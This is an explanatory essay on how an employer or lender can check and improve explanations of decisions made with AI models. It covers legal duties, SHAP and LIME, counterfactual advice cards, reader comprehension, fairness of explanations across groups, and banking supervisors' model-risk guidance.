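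Recruiters have other advantages. If an applicant points out that a gap in their CV was for caring, the recruiter can reconsider, explain the new decision and apply the same principle to the next person. A model can also write a reply that takes the caring into account, but that does not change how it scores the next CV unless the builder changes the instructions. One recruiter's prejudice also affects only the people they assess, whereas a fault in a widely used model could get the same applicant rejected by dozens of employers.

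## Checking the explanation, and what to do if it falls short

Suppose the employer drafts this reply to the applicant: "You scored 58, and we interview people who score 70 or more. The main reason for your score was a two-year gap in your employment. If you apply again, explaining the gap would improve your chances." Someone can check every claim before the reply goes out. The easiest checks come first, because a reply that fails them needs rewriting anyway.

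| Check | What to do | What failure looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The duty | Write each phrase of the law next to the sentence in the letter that answers it | A phrase has no sentence next to it |
| 2. The stated causes | Change each one in the saved prompt and run the model again | The interview rate moves no more than it does after a harmless rewording |
| 3. Stability | Repeat the test with new runs, other wordings and other settings | A different cause comes out on top |
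| 4. The advice | Make only the recommended change and run the model again | The result does not improve, or improves only under conditions the letter leaves out |
| 5. Understanding | Ask people outside the project what the letter means and what they would do next | Readers draw conclusions that the tests do not support |
| 6. Groups | Compare letters to similar applicants from different groups | One group gets vaguer or less accurate reasons |

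### Matching the explanation to the duty

The draft meets the requirements of some laws better than others. If a lender wrote it under Regulation B, the employment gap could count as a principal reason, but the sentence about scoring 58 could not. Under the GDPR, the applicant must be able to understand which data the employer used and how. If the software company instructed the model to penalise unexplained gaps, a letter that does not mention the instructions leaves out part of the procedure.

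An employer may owe explanations under several laws, so it should repeat this check for each. In *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues noted that discussion had focused on the AI Act, while other areas of law seemed underexplored.

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to work out which explanation methods suit which articles of the Act. They scored ten methods that appear in at least ten of 30 recent surveys, rating each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability and brevity. ChatGPT proposed the initial scores, and the researchers changed every one after comparing them with the literature.

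A lawyer on the team decided which properties each article requires. On their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must name only factors that influenced the output, leave out only irrelevant ones, stay stable and be short. It must also resist manipulation to some extent, which counts half as much as a full requirement. The overall score is the average of three categories:

overall = (faithfulness + robustness + brevity) / 3

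The table applies the formula to three of the methods. SHAP's robustness, for example, is (4 + 0.5 × 4) / 1.5 = 4, which becomes 0.80 when divided by the maximum of 5. DiCE is software that searches for counterfactuals.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall, Article 86 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

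The researchers judged SHAP more accurate, more stable and harder to manipulate than LIME. LIME got the lowest possible score for stability because its random sampling can produce a different explanation each time it runs.

Sovrano and colleagues warn that the results are not "proof of legal compliance" and are meaningful only as comparisons between these ten methods. They changed the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found the same rankings, but did not vary the 1-to-5 scores, which are matters of judgement. SHAP's perfect mark for faithfulness is especially debatable. It applies only to exact SHAP values, and Létoffé and colleagues' example of the licence and fluency in French shows that even exact values can credit a factor that made no difference to the result. The stability score is based on a fixed model and input, whereas a language model can score the same CV differently on each run.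 The ranking is a reasonable argument for trying SHAP before LIME, but the employer still has to test SHAP's results.

### Testing the causes, then testing them again

In the three-field example, the career gap passes the second check. Removing it raised the interview rate from 0.20 to 0.80, while harmless rewordings left the rate between 0.17 and 0.27. The draft also calls the gap the "main" reason, so the builder has to show that no other edit it tried had a larger effect. Those edits should include changes to names and ages.

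A builder that tests many details will find some effects by luck. If it tests ten details that make no difference, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). If it repeats the test with new runs for each effect it finds, and counts only the effects that appear both times, that chance falls to about 2.5%. The builder should therefore always use new runs to confirm a cause.

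Explanation methods also add instability. Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* that two methods, or one method with different comparison data, can give materially different accounts of the same decision. If the career gap ranks first when the builder compares the CV with one showing continuous employment, but limited experience ranks first when the builder removes all the dates, the letter should not call either one the main reason.

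This also gives a company room to choose the explanation it prefers. A lender could pick one that puts responsibility on the borrower, or use settings that make a sensitive attribute look unimportant. Bauer and colleagues consider this a risk even when nobody intends to mislead. The builder can limit this risk by writing down the method, comparison and number of runs before it sees any results, and by keeping the results it does not use.

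### What the advice promises

The fourth check is whether the advice has recourse validity and whether it still works by the time somebody can follow it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and suggests increasing her balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

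The bank's statement may be true of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000, but that description will no longer fit her. She has assumed that changes in her age and income will not affect the answer, and that saving more than $14,000 cannot hurt. She might also assume that the bank gives people like her the same advice. All of these assumptions can be false for a complicated model, and she could not tell that from the explanation.

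Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should attach a card stating which conclusions it supports and which it does not. One of their examples uses a simple model trained on old German credit data. It advises a rejected applicant with no savings to open a savings account and put in 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that:

- the advice holds for any larger amount, provided that the applicant does not open a checking account
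- housing and other loans make no difference
- a new job or more dependants could change the result

Hardly anyone would guess that opening a checking account could undo the benefit of saving. Without the card, an applicant could lose the loan because they did exactly what the bank suggested.

Formally, if f is the model's score, t the score needed and x′ the suggested change, then x′ is stable when f(x) ≥ t for every x in some box around x′. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative about the model if it has such a box, or if the same change works for everyone in a box around the original applicant, and that it is uninformative if neither box exists. The card gives the box's size because a box can be too small to be useful.

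Their card for SHAP values is more technical. A doctor who plots the values for age across similar patients may see them rise and conclude that the model gives older patients a higher risk. For one patient in the study, the model's prediction fell as age increased, because age also changed the SHAP values of other features. The card adds two lines showing how far the prediction moves when only age changes. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot to predict the effect of age.

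These cards depend on data in columns, which a CV does not have. A builder using a language model can instead test the advice under several likely conditions, such as another year of experience or a different vacancy, and should match the wording of the letter to the result. Suppose adding "two years caring for a parent" raised the interview rate from 0.20 to 0.60 in 30 runs. That is strong evidence that the change "would improve your chances", but not enough to say it "would have got you an interview", because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.77. A card for the applicant could read: "In our tests, explaining the gap made an interview more likely for this job, with this version of the software. It did not guarantee one, and we have not tested other jobs."

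Günther and colleagues suggest that builders could give deployers such cards under Article 13 of the AI Act, and that deployers could use them to write explanations under Article 86. The researchers have not yet tested whether the cards reduce misunderstanding, and a hurried reader might read the advice but skip the conditions.

### Whether readers understand the letter

The employer can test whether the letter is clear by giving it to people who have not worked on it and asking what counted against the applicant, what the applicant could change, whether that would guarantee an interview, and how to object. If they think that explaining the gap guarantees an interview, the letter has failed even if every sentence in it is true. Ten readers are enough to be useful, because if 15% of people would misread a sentence, a group of ten has an 80% chance of including at least one of them.

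Few evaluations go this far. The Nuffield Foundation's evidence review *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system affected the people whose cases it handled. It also found that evaluations under-represented comprehension, among other outcomes. Professional readers can struggle too. Górski cites research in which tax lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike the material they normally work with.

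Asking readers whether they trust the letter is a poor substitute for checking the explanation. According to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers in Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with help from AI. Some read how the AI worked, others how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. They gave all their answers on a seven-point scale.

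| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers attribute most of the effect to people feeling that the court respected them. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia similarly found that people saw an AI judge's decisions as fairer when the decisions were easier to interpret.

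These results may be welcome to courts, but they also show how much harm an unfaithful explanation could do. The participants could not check whether the explanation matched what the AI had done, so its accuracy cannot have persuaded them. A false explanation in the same respectful tone would presumably also have made them less likely to appeal, including those with a good case. The rulings were imagined, and people who have actually lost a job or benefit may be harder to persuade. Even so, an employer should not take a fall in complaints as evidence that its explanations have improved.

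A better test is whether an explanation helps people object to decisions that are wrong. The employer could give half its test readers a correct case and the other half a case in which the software dropped a job from the CV. If both groups are equally satisfied, the letter is not helping them find mistakes.

### Comparing explanations across groups

A model can explain the same decision differently for different people. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models a decision about a person, such as a job rejection, and asked them to justify it. The 80 scenarios covered hiring, credit, medical triage and legal judgments. Each had two versions that differed only in the person's name or another sign of their group.

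The two explanations differed by an average of 30 words, and in tone, certainty and reading level. The differences were highly statistically significant on all eight measures, but this is much weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because Veldanda ignored the direction of each difference and tested only whether its size was above zero. Almost any change to a prompt alters the text that follows, so comparing two white men's names would probably have produced significant differences too. The study did not make that comparison.

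The results that show which group got more are more informative. Women got explanations about 17 words longer than men's, with more separate reasons. People identified as Muslim got about 1.5 fewer reasons than people identified as Christian, though this result rests on only eight scenarios. For racial minorities, none of the reported differences was significant. Four of 25 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one.

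The differences between models were clearer. Paired explanations differed in length by an average of 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 13 words for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. A difference that large is unacceptable in a rejection letter, whether or not the person's group caused it.

Veldanda also instructed the two worst models either to ignore personal characteristics or to explain every decision in equal detail. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone, certainty or reading level. An employer could avoid most of these differences by using a fixed letter with blanks for the tested findings, which would leave the model little room to write more for one applicant than another.

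To check a product properly, the builder should add pairs of names from the same group and see whether the explanations differ more for pairs from different groups. It should also compare the accuracy of the explanations each group gets, which Veldanda did not measure. If a career gap was decisive for 40 men and 40 women, and the letters mention it to 35 of the men but only 20 of the women, the women get worse explanations even if theirs are longer. No human readers rated the explanations in the study, so we also can't tell from it which differences applicants would notice.

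### When the letter fails

The employer can easily repair some failures by adding a missing fact, rewording a promise or deleting advice that does not work. But if rewording the CV changes the result as much as removing the gap does, or if the provider retired the model before anyone tested it, the employer cannot honestly name a cause. It can still report the procedure, the cut-off and the failed search for a cause, but the applicant will not learn why they scored 58.

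Financial supervisors have dealt with a version of this problem for years. Banks use models to set prices, approve loans and calculate how much capital they need to survive losses. Supervisors expect banks to document, test and monitor those models, a practice known as model risk management. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, examines how well these expectations suit AI.

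Supervisors' rules for banks' models suit large language models badly. Supervisors want independent reviewers to judge whether a model's theory and assumptions are sound, but a model with billions of parameters has no list of assumptions to review. They also want banks to follow a set process when a model changes, but it is unclear what counts as a change in an AI model. Finally, they demand more scrutiny of riskier models, and a model that nobody can explain counts as riskier. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that the rules therefore make explainability most important for the models that lack it.

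Buying the model from another company makes all of this harder, because the supplier may refuse to reveal how the model works. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Japan's financial supervisor accepts checks of such models based on the best available information, whereas the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for use if the bank using it does not fully understand it.

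As a compromise, the paper proposes letting a supervisor accept a model that falls somewhat short on explainability if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and the bank adds safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, the supervisor could restrict their use to certain types of lending or impose an output floor. The floor limits the damage from a model's errors even when nobody understands them. Suppose the standard method requires €100 million of capital and the bank's own model requires only €60 million. With a floor of 90% of the standard amount, the bank would have to hold €90 million.

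An employer could adapt each of these ideas.

| Proposal for banks | Version for recruitment | What the applicant gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the complex model with a simpler one | Use the language model only if it clearly outperforms a scorecard | Possibly a better decision |
| Test stability often | Score each CV several times and send mixed results to a recruiter | Protection against an unlucky run |
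| Stop the model automatically when something unexpected happens | Stop if scores for a fixed set of test CVs suddenly shift | Protection against an unnoticed change |
| Restrict its use | Let the model order the applications but not reject anyone | A recruiter's decision |
| Set an output floor | Interview everyone who meets published criteria, whatever their score | A guaranteed interview for those who qualify |

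These measures make a bad decision less likely, which many applicants might value more than an explanation, but none of them explains the 58 or replaces an explanation that the law requires. Although a banking supervisor can relax its own expectations of a bank, it cannot waive a borrower's right to reasons under Regulation B or the GDPR.

### What supervisors have adopted

American supervisors have since left generative AI out of their main guidance. The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) on 17 April to replace guidance from 2011. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should still use their general risk management to decide what controls such systems need, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that the exclusion is not an exemption. The agencies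 said in April that they planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

For the models the guidance does cover, the agencies expect banks to check other companies' products even when the supplier keeps the code, data or method secret. They suggest that comparing a model with others may sometimes be more practical than evaluating its theory. However, they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, so the guidance gives a lender using a language model neither a firm rule nor a safe harbour.

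Singapore has taken the opposite approach. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. The requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect a year later. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* reports that the draft version held institutions responsible for the risks of AI they got from other companies. The authority had also worked with 24 financial companies on a toolkit, which Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) describes as covering generative AI.

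The UK's May 2023 principles for banks treat poor explainability as a source of model complexity and cover third-party models. In the EU, the European Banking Authority advised banks in 2023 to balance performance against explainability and avoid unnecessary complexity. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite both documents, neither of which is specifically about language models. EU lenders that use AI to score consumers will have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements from December 2027.

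Bauer and colleagues think supervisors should go further and accredit independent companies to explain credit models. Such a company would examine a lender's system in a secure environment, then write two reports. The borrower's report would give the main factors in the decision, realistic changes that could alter it and a statement of uncertainty, while the supervisor's would give figures on the whole system's stability and fairness. The company could not also advise the lender on designing its model, and would face extra scrutiny if it depended on a few large clients.

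This would make it harder for lenders to choose flattering explanations, and it could let an examiner see secret instructions without making them public. It would help less with examining the inside of a closed language model, because the lender has no such access to give. Bauer and colleagues also warn that accreditation can become a mere licence to do business if the testing standards are weak.

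### Not using the model for the decision

If no safeguard can supply the explanation that the law requires, the employer can stop using the model to decide. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors gives insurers similar options. Insurers can choose a simpler model when the risks are high or the explanation tools are inadequate, or use a complex model only to challenge and refine a traditional one. The employer could have its recruiters decide from the CVs and published criteria, then use the language model to look for good candidates they may have missed, so that nobody would lose an interview because of the model's score.

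Simpler methods can leave some people worse off. Bauer and colleagues warn that lenders who simplify their models to avoid difficult explanations may exclude borrowers with short credit histories, whom a complex model could have assessed more accurately. A scorecard could likewise exclude applicants with unusual careers. The employer should measure this loss by comparing both methods on past applications, because a supplier's claim that its model finds hidden talent doesn't show that a simpler method would miss it.

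The applicant who scored 58 still needs an answer. A recruiter who has not seen the score can reassess the CV, invite the applicant to explain the gap, and give reasons for the new decision. The employer should offer the same to everyone else the model rejected, because they may have lost interviews for the same unknown reason and not written to ask.
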